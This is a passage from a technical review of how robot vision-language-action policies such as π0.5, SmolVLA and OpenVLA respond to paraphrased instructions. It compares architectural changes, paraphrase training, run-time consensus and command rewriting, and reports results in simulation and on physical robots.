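2. Qwen still receives the image, but its text is always "perform the task". It can no longer provide any information about which task to do.
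3. A new action module learns from scratch to combine T5's features with the image and the robot's state.

The GSR version of SmolVLA puts T5's features where the original model expects its instruction, so that these features can interact with the image before reaching the action module. The GSR version of π0.5 does the same but also keeps the real instruction in π0.5's own language model. All the GSR versions were trained on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with only the training instructions.

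| Policy | Version | Training instructions | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Original | 98.2% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | T5 added | 97.0% | 47.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | GSR | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | Original | 72.0% | 4.5% |
| SmolVLA | T5 added | 76.0% | 13.5% |
| SmolVLA | GSR | 78.0% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | Original design, new action module | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | GSR | 91.0% | 75.6% |
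| π0.5 | GSR, trained twice as long | 96.0% | 75.8% |

Adding T5 while keeping the original instruction input made almost no difference to VLA-Adapter. Qwen's features already distinguish the ten fixed sentences used in training, so the policy gains little from learning to use T5 too. Yin and Zhang gave the two encoders conflicting instructions and confirmed that the policy mostly ignored T5. Success fell from 47.3% to 5.1% when Qwen received a wrong instruction and T5 the correct one, but only to 44.0% when the instructions were swapped. GSR forces the policy to use T5 by removing the task from Qwen's input.

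In SmolVLA, by contrast, success fell from 13.5% to 2–3% whichever encoder received the wrong instruction, so the policy seems to have needed both to receive the same one. SmolVLA's GSR version removes the original instruction and also moves T5's features to an earlier point in the network. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

The large gains for VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA show that a policy can learn to handle many new wordings without training on any. They are weaker evidence that the original features already encoded the task. GSR replaces Qwen's features with T5's, so it would also help if Qwen had failed to connect "range" with "stove" and T5 had succeeded. A more direct test would keep Qwen's features and train a new action module to ignore the wording directions.

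For π0.5, GSR tests something different, because the original instruction stays in place. Success fell by 72.7 points when π0.5's own language model received the wrong instruction but by only 1.6 points when T5 did, so T5 evidently had little control over the movement. Yin and Zhang trained each version with a single random seed, so the two-point improvement from GSR may be variation between training runs.

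Freezing a language model to protect its knowledge of synonyms may not be enough to make a policy robust to rewording. Yin and Zhang note that SmolVLA is the most sensitive to rewording of the three policies, even though its text component is entirely frozen. Fine-tuning therefore cannot have made that component's representations of synonyms less similar. A frozen encoder may help only if its features for equivalent sentences are close enough for the action module to treat them alike.

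### Separating language from vision

Yin and Zhang also built a policy, ParaVLA, that has no vision-language model. T5 encodes the instruction, DINOv2 encodes the images, and an action module combines them. ParaVLA has 0.33 billion parameters. It succeeded 92% of the time with the training instructions and 91% with the handwritten paraphrases.

ParaVLA's reported robustness to ten handwritten paraphrases is near-perfect, but its success rate on LIBERO-Para was 72.5%, about 20 points below its score on training instructions. The handwritten paraphrases are much easier because they all keep the objects' names or change them only slightly, such as "stovetop" for "stove" and "bottle of wine" for "wine bottle". ParaVLA's result on LIBERO-Para is still impressive for its size, since the larger π0.5, with 3.6 billion parameters, scored 73.6%.

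Replacing T5 in ParaVLA with the language decoder from SmolVLM, the vision-language model inside SmolVLA, reduced success with paraphrases to 41%, but success with training instructions only to 85%. This test isolates the effect of the text encoder better than GSR does, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

ParaVLA's results also count against one part of their explanation, that encoding the image and instruction together is the root cause of the instability. ParaVLA keeps the two apart until the action module, but it still became highly sensitive to wording when it used SmolVLM's decoder. A text encoder can evidently cause the problem on its own, though joint encoding may make it worse, as the fixed-image test suggests for VLA-Adapter.

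### Where other policies represent the instruction

The last-block swap almost fully repaired VLA-Adapter's predictions, but replacing the language features at any one layer recovered at most 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Yin and Zhang infer that these two policies spread task information across many layers.

Grant and colleagues nevertheless restored nearly all of π0.5's performance with a single-layer edit. The two results probably differ because the researchers changed different things. Yin and Zhang changed one layer's *keys and values*, which other parts of the network use when they attend to the instruction at that layer, so later layers still had the paraphrase's own features. Grant and colleagues changed the *residual stream*, the running set of features that each layer passes to the next, so their edit affected every later layer too. A single edit may therefore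 restore the task even when replacing one layer's keys and values gives a low recovery score.

Grant and colleagues could also specify a task for π0.5 by adding a single direction to the features at every instruction position in layer 2 of the language model. The direction was the average difference between the features of the true instruction and those of the filler. The policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 2 for another task's direction. The words of the instruction therefore seem to share a common representation of the goal.

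In SmolVLA, adding a separate difference at each position succeeded in 26 of 50 attempts, but adding one averaged direction failed in all 150. SmolVLA may tie its task information to particular word positions, in which case a paraphrase that moves or replaces words could easily disrupt it. That would fit SmolVLA's extreme sensitivity to wording. But averaging also cut X-VLA's successes from 50 in 90 attempts to 14, even though X-VLA handles extra words well. Grant and colleagues did not test paraphrases in this experiment, so the link to wording remains a conjecture.

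Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared several kinds of rewording in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations of the LIBERO Long tasks. They replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, more general terms or names of objects absent from the scene, reversed directions such as "left", or deleted the whole instruction. They measured how each edit changed the models' features and the match between the predicted and demonstrated movements.

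In GR00T, naming an object absent from the scene had almost the same estimated effect on the prediction as using a synonym. π0.5's features also changed little in either case. Features that stay stable under paraphrase are therefore no better evidence of understanding than success rates that stay stable. Testing on Long probably contributed to these results, because its scenes mostly reveal the task without the instruction.

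In Wulff and Cangelosi's experiment, reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects on GR00T's predictions, even though the model's features changed comparatively little. Yin and Zhang's explanation also depends on a modest shift in features causing a large change in movement. But reversing a direction changes the instruction's meaning, so a large response may be appropriate.

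Their layer-by-layer results deserve more confidence for GR00T than for π0.5. To avoid running a separate swap for every layer, they estimated its effect from the gradient of the prediction error M:

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_changed) · ∇M

where a_clean and a_changed are a layer's features with the original and altered instructions. When they checked these estimates against actual swaps, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. Their finding that π0.5 is more sensitive to verbs than to nouns comes from these estimates, so it doesn't seriously challenge the evidence from LIBERO-Para that object names matter more. They also never let either policy act on its predictions, so they could not measure how any of these changes affected success.

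### Could it still be keyword matching?

Kim and colleagues say models fail on LIBERO-Para because they match keywords and don't identify the task. They class 92.2% of VLA-Adapter's failures as planning errors, but Yin and Zhang's explanation also predicts such errors, because a disrupted action module could send the arm off its usual path.

The handwritten paraphrases do little to distinguish the two explanations. They keep nearly all the object names, so a policy that only matched keywords would still have most of the words it needed to identify the task. Its movements could then score well on the retrieval measure even if it couldn't recognize synonyms.

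GSR did help with new object names. About half of LIBERO-Para's instructions rename an object, and Kim and colleagues found that VLA-Adapter succeeded on 29% of those. The GSR version scored 70.9% overall, so even if it succeeded on every other paraphrase, it must have succeeded on at least about 45% of the instructions that rename an object. But T5 may encode more synonyms in a form that the action module can use, which is consistent with both explanations.

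A result from Grant and colleagues fits keyword matching better. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. A policy that responds to "bowl" and "stove" but not to "do not" would behave this way. But the test is small, and training on demonstrations gives a policy no examples of correctly doing nothing.

Both explanations could be right for different paraphrases. When a sentence is restructured, the model's features might still encode the task but shift enough to disrupt the movement, while a new object name might prevent the model from identifying the task. LIBERO-Para labels its paraphrases by what changed, so researchers could remove the wording directions separately for each type. If success recovered for restructured sentences but not for renamed objects, that would suggest the policy loses the task only when objects are renamed.

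## Attempts to remove the sensitivity

GSR made VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA less sensitive to rewording by changing their architecture while still training on one sentence per task. Other researchers have kept the architecture and trained on more sentences, or left the policy unchanged and modified its input at run time. Each remedy is based on a different guess about why rewording hurts performance, so whether it works is evidence about the cause.

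### New labels for old demonstrations

Rewriting a demonstration's label takes very little effort, while recording a new demonstration requires a robot and a skilled operator. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presents DIAL, a method that gives recorded demonstrations more varied labels. The paper's dataset had 80,000 demonstrations, which operators had recorded in response to 551 structured commands, or about 145 per command.

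1. Crowd workers looked at the first and last frames of 2,800 demonstrations and wrote how they would tell a robot to get from one to the other.
2. The researchers used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence matches an image.
3. They scored every demonstration against 18,719 candidate sentences from the crowd workers and from GPT-3. They kept each match to which CLIP gave a probability of at least 20%, which produced 38,516 relabeled demonstrations.
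4. They trained a policy on the recordings with both the old labels and the new ones.

DIAL raised a physical robot's success rate from 42.5% to 60.0% on 60 instructions that were absent from training. Much of the gain came from instructions with spatial descriptions, such as "raise the left most can", where success rose from 46% to 68%. On rephrased commands, success rose only from 60.0% to 66.7%. Those percentages fit 9 and 10 successes in 15 attempts, so DIAL's results provide almost no evidence about paraphrases.

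A new label seems to help only if it is still true of the recording. When Xiao and colleagues tried simpler methods for comparison, replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list, without checking the images, lowered overall success from 42.5% to 27.5%. Replacing whole instructions with GPT-3's alternatives lowered it to 30.0%. Accuracy also mattered for DIAL's own labels. When the researchers gave every demonstration ten labels, only about 57% of the labels were correct, and success was 35.0%.

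Longer labels are another option. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim and colleagues had a model describe the motion, the scene, the arm's pose and the purpose of each step in existing demonstrations. A second model wrote similar descriptions while the robot worked, and the success rate on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, rose by 5 percentage points. These descriptions add information to the instruction, so the gain doesn't show whether the policy handles paraphrases better.

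### A controlled training experiment

DIAL's new labels often differed from the old ones in content as well as wording. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports an experiment that tried to change only the wording. The researchers trained base OpenVLA further on its own Spatial demonstrations. They kept the recorded actions but replaced each label with one of 210 paraphrases, 21 per task. They gave a control policy the same extra training with the ten original sentences.

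The extra training used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. It was short, at 2,000 steps of eight examples each. Those 16,000 examples are less than a third of one pass through the roughly 53,000 recorded frames.

| Policy | Training instructions | Paraphrases | Withheld phrasings | Wrong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base OpenVLA | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Extra training on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
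| Extra training on original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | – |

The performance loss from paraphrasing fell from 38.0 points to nothing measurable, while the control policy still lost 32.0 points. In a second pair of training runs, the losses were 2.0 and 36.8 points, respectively.

The paraphrases in the third column were in the training set, so the policy could have memorized them as additional labels. The withheld phrasings test for this because no policy had trained on them. They were more conversational, with polite openings and filler words. The performance of the policy trained on paraphrases did not drop on these either. They were easier for base OpenVLA than the other paraphrases, so the best evidence of transfer is the trained policy's 27.2-point lead over the control policy.

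Any further training might change how a policy responds to paraphrases, so without the control policy the researchers could not tell whether the new sentences or the additional training steps had removed the sensitivity to rewording. They also needed the wrong-instruction test to check that the retrained policy had not simply stopped using the instructions. The retrained policy's language share stayed at 97%.

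The same method worked on Goal. Base OpenVLA had lost 36.8 points when instructions were paraphrased. After the extra training it lost 4.0, while its control lost 43.6. OpenVLA-OFT's loss fell from 10.4 points to zero, while its control lost 10.0. With the training instructions, both OpenVLA-OFT and its control did about three points worse after the extra training, so the additional steps caused that loss, not the paraphrases.

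The extra training did not change OpenVLA's architecture, which still processes the words and the image together in one language model. This weakens Yin and Zhang's argument that the architecture causes the sensitivity, at least for OpenVLA. A narrow set of training sentences is enough to explain most of its drop in performance on reworded instructions, although other architectures may be harder to fix with extra training.

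The training loss shows how narrow the original policy was. At the first step of a related run, the loss was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase. This loss is the average negative log of the probability the policy gives to each correct action token, so the typical probability fell from e^(−0.0002) ≈ 99.98% to e^(−2.68) ≈ 7%. Very little extra training repaired this, even for phrasings that were not in the training data, so much of the pretrained model's knowledge of language had probably survived fine-tuning.

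In that related run, the researchers also added a penalty whenever the training instruction and a paraphrase produced different predictions. The penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of training on the paraphrases. Typing errors, which were absent from training, still lowered the retrained policy's performance by 6.8 points, though this drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

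It is unclear whether the retrained policy still notices small changes of meaning. The author who labeled the paraphrases judged that some of them changed the task. On the Spatial paraphrases with that label, the retrained policy lost only 1.9 points, while the control policy lost 40.2. If those paraphrases really described a different task, a robot that followed them should have failed the original success test. The retrained policy may therefore have learned to ignore differences that matter, or the labels may have been too strict. The language share can't show which explanation is right, because the wrong-instruction test only swaps whole tasks.

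Training on more wordings also doesn't teach new tasks. On *RoboFollow*, π0.5 was no better at following new combinations of familiar words when it was trained on five wordings per task instead of one.

### A policy that trained on rewordings and stayed brittle

The π0 policy that Watts and Cui tested had also trained on rewordings of each task, but changing one word could still shift its success rate by up to 61 points. They measured a 20% relative improvement on naturally phrased requests from training on rewordings. They also cite a multilingual study in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved the sensitivity. Both effects are much smaller than the one in OpenVLA.

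The results differ partly because Watts and Cui searched for extreme cases, while the OpenVLA experiment averaged success over 30 paraphrases, three for each of ten tasks. If one paraphrase had failed every time, average success would have fallen by only about 82/30 ≈ 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the retrained policy's change in success ran from −4.0 to +8.0 points, so the experiment could have missed a few very bad wordings.

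The kinds of rewording also differ. Many of π0's large swings came from changing an object's name or adding a color word, while the paraphrases for OpenVLA were designed to avoid such changes.

The test tasks also differ. OpenVLA had trained on all ten of its test tasks, in the same scenes. For most of π0's twelve main test tasks, the benchmark's instruction included at least one noun that never occurred in π0's training language. Rewording the training instructions exposes a policy to more phrasings of the tasks it trains on, but may not help much with an object that is never named in the demonstrations.

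These explanations could be tested directly by running Watts and Cui's search for single-word changes, including changes to object names, on the retrained OpenVLA. If performance still varied widely, the two results would be compatible, and retraining would have removed less of the sensitivity than the near-zero average drop in performance suggests.

### Averaging over wordings

Training again isn't always possible, so researchers have also tried to reduce the sensitivity at run time. Language models often answer more accurately when software samples several answers to a question and keeps the most common one. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* adapts this to robots. At every step, the policy predicts one movement for each of several wordings, and the robot carries out the *medoid*, the prediction with the smallest total distance to the others:

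k* = argmin_k Σ_{j≠k} d(A⁽ᵏ⁾, A⁽ʲ⁾)

where A⁽ᵏ⁾ is the movement predicted for wording k and d is the distance between two movements. The medoid is always one of the policy's own predictions. An average might not be a sensible movement at all. If half the predictions reach around the left side of a cup and half around the right, their average goes straight into it.

The reason for expecting this to help, and the reason it can fail, are easier to derive for the average. Suppose that the right movement is a*, and that the prediction for wording k misses it in two ways:

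A⁽ᵏ⁾ = a* + b_k + ε_k

Here b_k is a bias, an error that this wording produces every time. The term ε_k is random noise that averages zero and is independent between predictions. The average of K predictions then has the error

Ā − a* = (1/K) Σ b_k + (1/K) Σ ε_k

Squaring this error and taking its expected value removes every product of a bias and a noise term, since the noise averages zero, and every product of two different noise terms, since they are independent. What remains is

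E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

If the noise has the same variance σ² for every wording, the second term is σ²/K, which shrinks as K grows. The first term, the squared average bias, shrinks only if the biases of different wordings cancel.

Suppose the hand has to move along a line, the noise is typically 2 mm, the training instruction has no bias, and every paraphrase sends the hand 3 mm too far to the left.

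| Predictions averaged | Squared bias | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instruction, once | 0 | 4 | 2.0 mm |
| Training instruction, four samples | 0 | 1 | 1.0 mm |
| One paraphrase, once | 9 | 4 | 3.6 mm |
| Four paraphrases | 9 | 1 | 3.2 mm |
| Training instruction and three paraphrases | 5.1 | 1 | 2.5 mm |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the two numbers before it. Averaging a million paraphrases would still leave an error of 3 mm. Averaging the training instruction with three paraphrases gives a worse result than using that instruction alone, because the paraphrases' bias outweighs the reduction in noise. If two of four paraphrases erred 3 mm to the left and the other two 3 mm to the right, the bias would cancel and the error would be only 1 mm.

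Base OpenVLA's success rates on Spatial follow the pattern of shared bias. Each row below represents 250 attempts.

| What determines the movement at each step | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% | – |
| Medoid of four samples with the training instruction | 86.4% | +0.8 points |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% | −16.8 points |
| Medoid of four samples with one paraphrase | 58.0% | −27.6 points |
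| Paraphrase with the most confident prediction | 57.6% | −28.0 points |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% | −32.4 points |
| One paraphrase for the whole attempt | 47.6% | −38.0 points |

Including the paraphrases lowered performance by 16.8 points compared with using only the training instruction. The sampling control shows that taking the medoid did not cause the drop. There, the same code took the medoid of four random samples for the training instruction, which did no harm. It also brought no clear benefit, because there was little noise to remove.

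Predictions were noisier for paraphrases. Taking the medoid of four samples for a single paraphrase gave a success rate 10.4 points higher than the policy's ordinary prediction. The rate was still 27.6 points lower than with the training instruction, as one would expect if most of the error is a bias that sampling can't remove.

A user's robot would not have access to the training instruction, so the most realistic version uses the medoid of three paraphrases. It gained 5.6 points over a single paraphrase, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the paraphrase with the most confident prediction gained 10.0 points. But when the training instruction was one of four options, the policy was most confident in it at only 37% of steps, so its confidence does not reliably identify the wording it was trained on.

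The medoid often came from a different paraphrase at each step, but the evidence suggests that this switching did not cause the harm. Choosing one of the four wordings at random for each attempt lowered performance by 27.2 points, while choosing again at every step lowered it by only 19.2. When the wording changes often, a bad one affects a single step rather than the whole attempt.

After the extra training on paraphrases, using the medoid was no longer harmful, but it brought no measurable benefit. It also slows the robot, because OpenVLA-OFT takes about three times as long to predict movements for four wordings as for one, even when the software processes them together.

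Disagreement between paraphrases may have a more modest use as a warning of failure. The researchers measured it for OpenVLA-OFT on a version of Spatial with an extra mug on the table. When they compared attempts that would fail with attempts that would succeed, the failing attempt showed more disagreement about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This signal is weak, but it is present from the first prediction, before the robot has done anything wrong.

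### Rewriting the command before the robot moves

Software can also replace the user's words with words the policy handles better. The simplest way is to substitute the most similar sentence from the policy's training data. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measuring similarity by the overlap in three-letter sequences found the right sentence for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases, but for only 75.7% of the restructured sentences on Spatial. A pretrained sentence encoder did worse on these restructured sentences, at 62.9%.

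The researchers did not run the robot with the retrieved sentences, but their other results allow a rough estimate. If base OpenVLA succeeds 85.6% of the time with the right sentence and 2.4% with a wrong one, its success on restructured Spatial instructions would be about

0.757 × 85.6 + 0.243 × 2.4 ≈ 65%

This result is far better than the policy's 37.6% without help, but worse than the 79.2% of the policy trained on paraphrases. A more serious problem is that the method allows only the tasks on the list. "Turn off the stove" would probably become "turn on the stove", and the robot would do the opposite of what the user asked.

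Watts and Cui developed a version that can be applied to new tasks, using general rules about wording.

1. They collected 5,453 wordings of 228 tasks and scored each one with π0. Eight of the tasks had simulations, so they ran the robot. For the others, they measured how far the predicted gripper movements were from a human demonstration's. Where they could compare the two scores, the correlation was 0.54.
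2. A language model turned this evidence into 10 to 20 rules. One says to keep "plate" and not replace it with "dish", and another changes "onto" to "on".
3. When a command arrives, a model with access to the camera image writes notes on it. A second model uses the notes and the rules to rewrite the command once, and π0 carries out the result.

They tested the rules on twelve tasks that had not been used as evidence for them. π0's success rate rose by 16% to 27% in relative terms, depending on the kind of request and on which of three models rewrote it. Because π0 started with a success rate of about a quarter, this is a gain of roughly 4 to 6 percentage points. The table averages over the three rewriting models. The fourth column and the 25.9% are calculated from the published relative gains.

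| Requests | Unchanged | Rewritten without rules | Rewritten with rules | CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately convoluted | 24.5% | 24.3% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 25.9% | 28.2% | – |
| Natural, written by a model | 26.0% | 28.8% | 30.7% | 22.8% |
| Benchmark's own instructions | 36.1% | 30.5% | – | 26.4% |

On people's requests, rewriting the command without the rules produced more than half of the gain, and the rules added about 2 points. On convoluted requests, rewriting without the rules had no effect, so the whole gain came from the rules. Even with the rules, π0 did worse on people's requests than on the benchmark's own instructions. Rewriting those instructions without the rules lowered success, but this result is uncertain because there was only one instruction for each of twelve tasks.

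Watts and Cui report very small p-values, but their test treats each request as independent. The 363 requests from people cover only twelve tasks, and requests for the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The gain on another twelve tasks could therefore differ more than you would expect from the p-values.

CoVer, in the last column, is a form of *test-time verification*. At every step, π0 predicts five movements for each of eight rewordings, and a separately trained model picks the best of the 40. In Watts and Cui's comparison, CoVer did worse than leaving the command unchanged on all three sets of requests they tested. They had reason to favor their own method, but they checked that CoVer's software reproduced its published baseline results with the verifier switched off, and scoring success the way CoVer's developers do didn't change the conclusion. A verifier helps only if it recognizes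 good movements more reliably than the policy does, which it apparently did not do here.

The rules raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on LIBERO tasks it had trained on. The largest gain came from changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove", which raised success by 45 percentage points on about nine of the 200 test requests. If most of those nine were for tasks π0.5 had trained on, this substitution explains most of the improvement. The rules made no difference on tasks it had not trained on.

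This fits the results of training on paraphrases. In familiar tasks, π0.5 has usually learned the movement, and restoring the words it learned with that movement is enough to recover it. But rewriting the instruction leaves the policy as brittle as before, so it fixes only problems that someone has already found. It also adds a delay of about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model.

### Giving the words more influence

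Two methods from January 2026 are based on a different diagnosis, that the image overwhelms the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines training on paraphrases with a change at run time, when the policy subtracts its prediction without the instruction from its prediction with it and exaggerates the difference. This change has the same form as classifier-free guidance, which made π0.5 worse on *RoboFollow*.

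Their theoretical argument assumes that a prediction is roughly the sum of an image term and a language term, so subtracting the prediction made without words leaves only the language term. But this sum leaves out grounding. The instruction "pick up the bowl" should move the arm left in one scene and right in another, so its effect has to depend on the image.

Zhan and colleagues tested both parts on π0 and π0.5, training every version for the same number of steps. The third column below gives average success on LIBERO-Goal across five kinds of rewording, which include adding distracting remarks and replacing object names with descriptions. The last two columns give success with an empty instruction.

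| Policy | Version | Goal, reworded | Empty, all suites | Empty, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Original | 45.1% | 25.2% | 4.6% |
| π0 | Subtraction | 49.3% | 63.4% | 6.8% |
| π0 | Paraphrase training | 66.8% | 41.9% | 9.8% |
| π0 | Both | 65.5% | 69.7% | 9.8% |
| π0.5 | Original | 75.6% | 50.1% | 11.4% |
| π0.5 | Subtraction | 76.4% | 70.5% | 10.8% |
| π0.5 | Paraphrase training | 75.6% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
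| π0.5 | Both | 78.7% | 70.3% | 10.2% |

Training on paraphrases raised π0's success with reworded instructions by 21.7 points, which agrees with the OpenVLA experiment, but it had no effect on π0.5 on this set. With paraphrases from a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, it raised π0.5's average over four of the five kinds of rewording from 63.3% to 69.4%, so whether it helps the stronger policy depends on the test. Object descriptions remained hard. With or without the extra paraphrases, π0.5 succeeded about 30% of the time on the type that includes calling a wine bottle a container for "grape-based drinks".

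The paper's headline result is a larger gain. The two parts together raised π0's average success over nine conditions from 52.4% to 82.2%. But most of these conditions remove or damage the instruction, for example by masking up to 80% of its words. On ordinary paraphrases across the four suites, success was 91.3% before and 91.4% after. The improvement therefore comes mainly from doing the right task with little or no information from the words, which a policy can do only where the scene alone shows which task to do. On Goal, π0's success with an empty instruction stayed at about 10% or less.

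This is nearly the opposite of what the subtraction was meant to do. With an empty instruction, the two predictions are the same, so there is no difference to exaggerate. The rise from 25.2% to 63.4% must therefore come from a change in training, presumably practice at predicting without an instruction. Zhan and colleagues say their policy may hesitate when a command is as vague as "do something", but its success rate with that exact command rose from 26.3% to 62.5%.

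In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the same problem during training. They first trained a policy without instructions. It succeeded 90.2% of the time on LIBERO's Spatial suite, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but only 9.8% on Goal. On 24 RoboCasa tasks it succeeded 44.7% of the time, close to the 47.8% for the same policy with instructions, so RoboCasa, like most of LIBERO, requires little use of language.

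Their remedy rests on a ratio between two policies, one with the instruction ℓ and one with only the image v. Bayes' rule gives

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is large when someone who watched the movement could guess the instruction much better than someone who saw only the scene, so training to increase it should reward movements that reflect the words.

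LangForce estimates both policies with one network. It adds 64 special tokens that collect information for the part that produces movement. Each token can use only what comes before it, so special tokens placed before the instruction contain information from the image alone. Placing them after the instruction lets them contain information from both, and only this arrangement controls the robot.

On four SimplerEnv tasks, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the special tokens, without the new training objective, raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A physical arm picking up four kinds of vegetable succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts with LangForce and 71 without it.

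It is less clear that LangForce works for the reason its designers give. Lian and colleagues point out that, once the scene is known, an action can carry at most H(ℓ | v) of information about the instruction, where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. With one sentence per task, this limit equals the scene entropy. Where the scene entropy is zero, as in LIBERO-Object, no training objective can raise the limit.

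The implemented objective also differs from the formula. It rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the image and the special tokens in the arrangement where those tokens depend only on the image, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The reward may instead help by keeping the pretrained language abilities in use. After robot training, the ordinary policy answered a mathematics question with gibberish, while the LangForce version could still solve it.

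The main experiments use only the benchmarks' usual instructions, without paraphrases, so they do not show that LangForce makes robots less sensitive to rewording. On *RoboFollow*, LangForce did not improve on the policy it extends. Lian and colleagues themselves regard better data as the long-term solution, and recommend collecting more demonstrations in scenes where several tasks are possible.

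## Physical robots and systems that use a language model to interpret commands

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated arms and open models that a university laboratory can run. Companies train larger systems on much more varied data, which might help those systems handle rewording better. Tests on physical robots are rarer, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. The companies that built the systems ran most of these physical tests.

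### One apple, fifteen instructions

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), from an outside group at the University of Washington, reports the most detailed wording test of π0.5. It compares π0.5 with the group's own system, ARCHITECT, in which a large language model writes a short program for each request. The task was to put an apple in a pan. The apple always started in the same place, and only the wording of the instruction changed. The test apparently used a physical Franka arm, as the paper's main experiments do.

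| Instruction | π0.5 | ARCHITECT |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the red apple in the pan" (the default) | Success | Success |
| "Grab the apple and set it on the pan" | Success | Success |
| "Lift the apple and rest it on the pan" | Success | Success |
| "The apple should be picked up and placed on the pan" | Success | Success |
| "apple on pan" | Success | Success |
| A 41-word version that describes the scene first | Success | Failure |
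| "Take the apple and place it onto the pan" | Failure | Success |
| "Move the apple onto the pan" | Failure | Success |
| "Onto the pan, place the apple" | Failure | Success |
| "Pick up the apple … and place it onto the pan sitting nearby" | Failure | Success |
| "Relocate the fruit so that it sits on the pan" | Failure | Success |
| "pickup teh appel an put it on the frying pan" | Failure | Success |
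| A version that also says how to approach, grip and release | Failure | Success |
| "Put the apple away" | Failure | Success |
| "Move the apple" | Failure | Failure |

The last two instructions don't mention the pan, so putting the apple somewhere else isn't clearly a failure. With the other twelve rewordings, π0.5 succeeded five times and ARCHITECT eleven.

Chen and colleagues don't give the number of attempts per wording. Every result is a complete success or a complete failure, which is what one attempt each would produce, so any single row could be luck. The overall pattern is harder to explain that way. If π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time whatever the wording, the probability of seven or more failures in twelve would be

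Σ C(12, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.04, for k from 7 to 12

and at a true rate of 90% it would be about 0.00005. Wording very probably mattered, then, even though the table can't show which wordings are reliably bad.

π0.5 failed with four of the five rewordings that contain "onto" and three of the seven that don't. Each of those three has some other oddity: "fruit" for "apple", misspellings, or a string of extra conditions. Watts and Cui's rewriting rules for π0 include changing "onto" to "on". Twelve rewordings are far too few to establish that π0.5 also has trouble with "onto", but swapping that one word over a few dozen attempts would show whether it does.

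In every failure, π0.5 got no more than about a fifth of the way through the task, so it never carried the apple to the pan. It may have misinterpreted the request, or it may have reached for the apple and missed.

These results look much worse than some of π0.5's scores in simulation. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, paraphrasing the instructions barely lowered its score, but *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* found that it usually succeeded there even with the wrong instruction. It had also been trained on the LIBERO tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues apparently did not train it further on their own tasks.

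The researchers' main comparison covered eight tasks, with ten attempts per task for each system. π0.5 succeeded in 36% of attempts on average and π0 in about 28%. The researchers noticed that both policies' results varied with the phrasing, but they changed the objects' positions along with the wording in each attempt, so these figures can't separate the two effects. The choice of object also mattered a great deal. π0.5 put a block in a basket in all ten attempts, but a baseball in a bucket in only two.

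### Google DeepMind's tests

Google DeepMind has made rewording a standard part of how it evaluates its Gemini Robotics models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the procedure for the first of them, a VLA built on Gemini 2.0. A two-armed robot had four tasks in a scene with things to pack into a lunch bag. The developers reworded each task's instruction in four ways. For "Put the brown bar in the top pocket of the lunch bag", these were:

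- typing errors: "Put the brwn bar into the top pckt of the lnch bag"
- Spanish: "Coloque la barra marrón en el bolsillo superior de la bolsa del almuerzo"
- rephrasing: "Put the brown bar into the lunch bag's top pocket"
- added or changed description: "Pack the brown bar in the top of the lunch bag"

This design is better than that of most LIBERO suites because four tasks share one scene, which gives a scene entropy of about 2 bits. A policy that ignored the instructions would therefore usually do the wrong task.

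Gemini Robotics handled reworded instructions better than a diffusion policy and Google DeepMind's reimplementation of π0 did. The comparison used an 85-task benchmark in which 28% of the tasks, or about 24, had reworded instructions. Operators ran each task several times, testing the models back to back in random order to keep the comparison fair. When the instructions were in a new language, the other two models failed almost completely, while Gemini Robotics scored above zero.

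The developers suspect that Gemini Robotics leads because of its larger vision-language model and varied training data. They trained all three models on the same data mixture, so data alone can't explain the lead. But the models differ in more than size, so the result doesn't show how much the language model contributed.

The benchmark's main measure, a progress score between 0 and 1, also gives credit for instructions the robot only partly followed. A robot that puts the bar in the wrong pocket of the lunch bag still gets 0.75. Putting the grapes in the wrong compartment earns 0.5, so a policy that understood "grapes" and "box" but not "right" or "left" could still get half the credit. The developers also publish success rates, which better show whether the robot followed the whole sentence.

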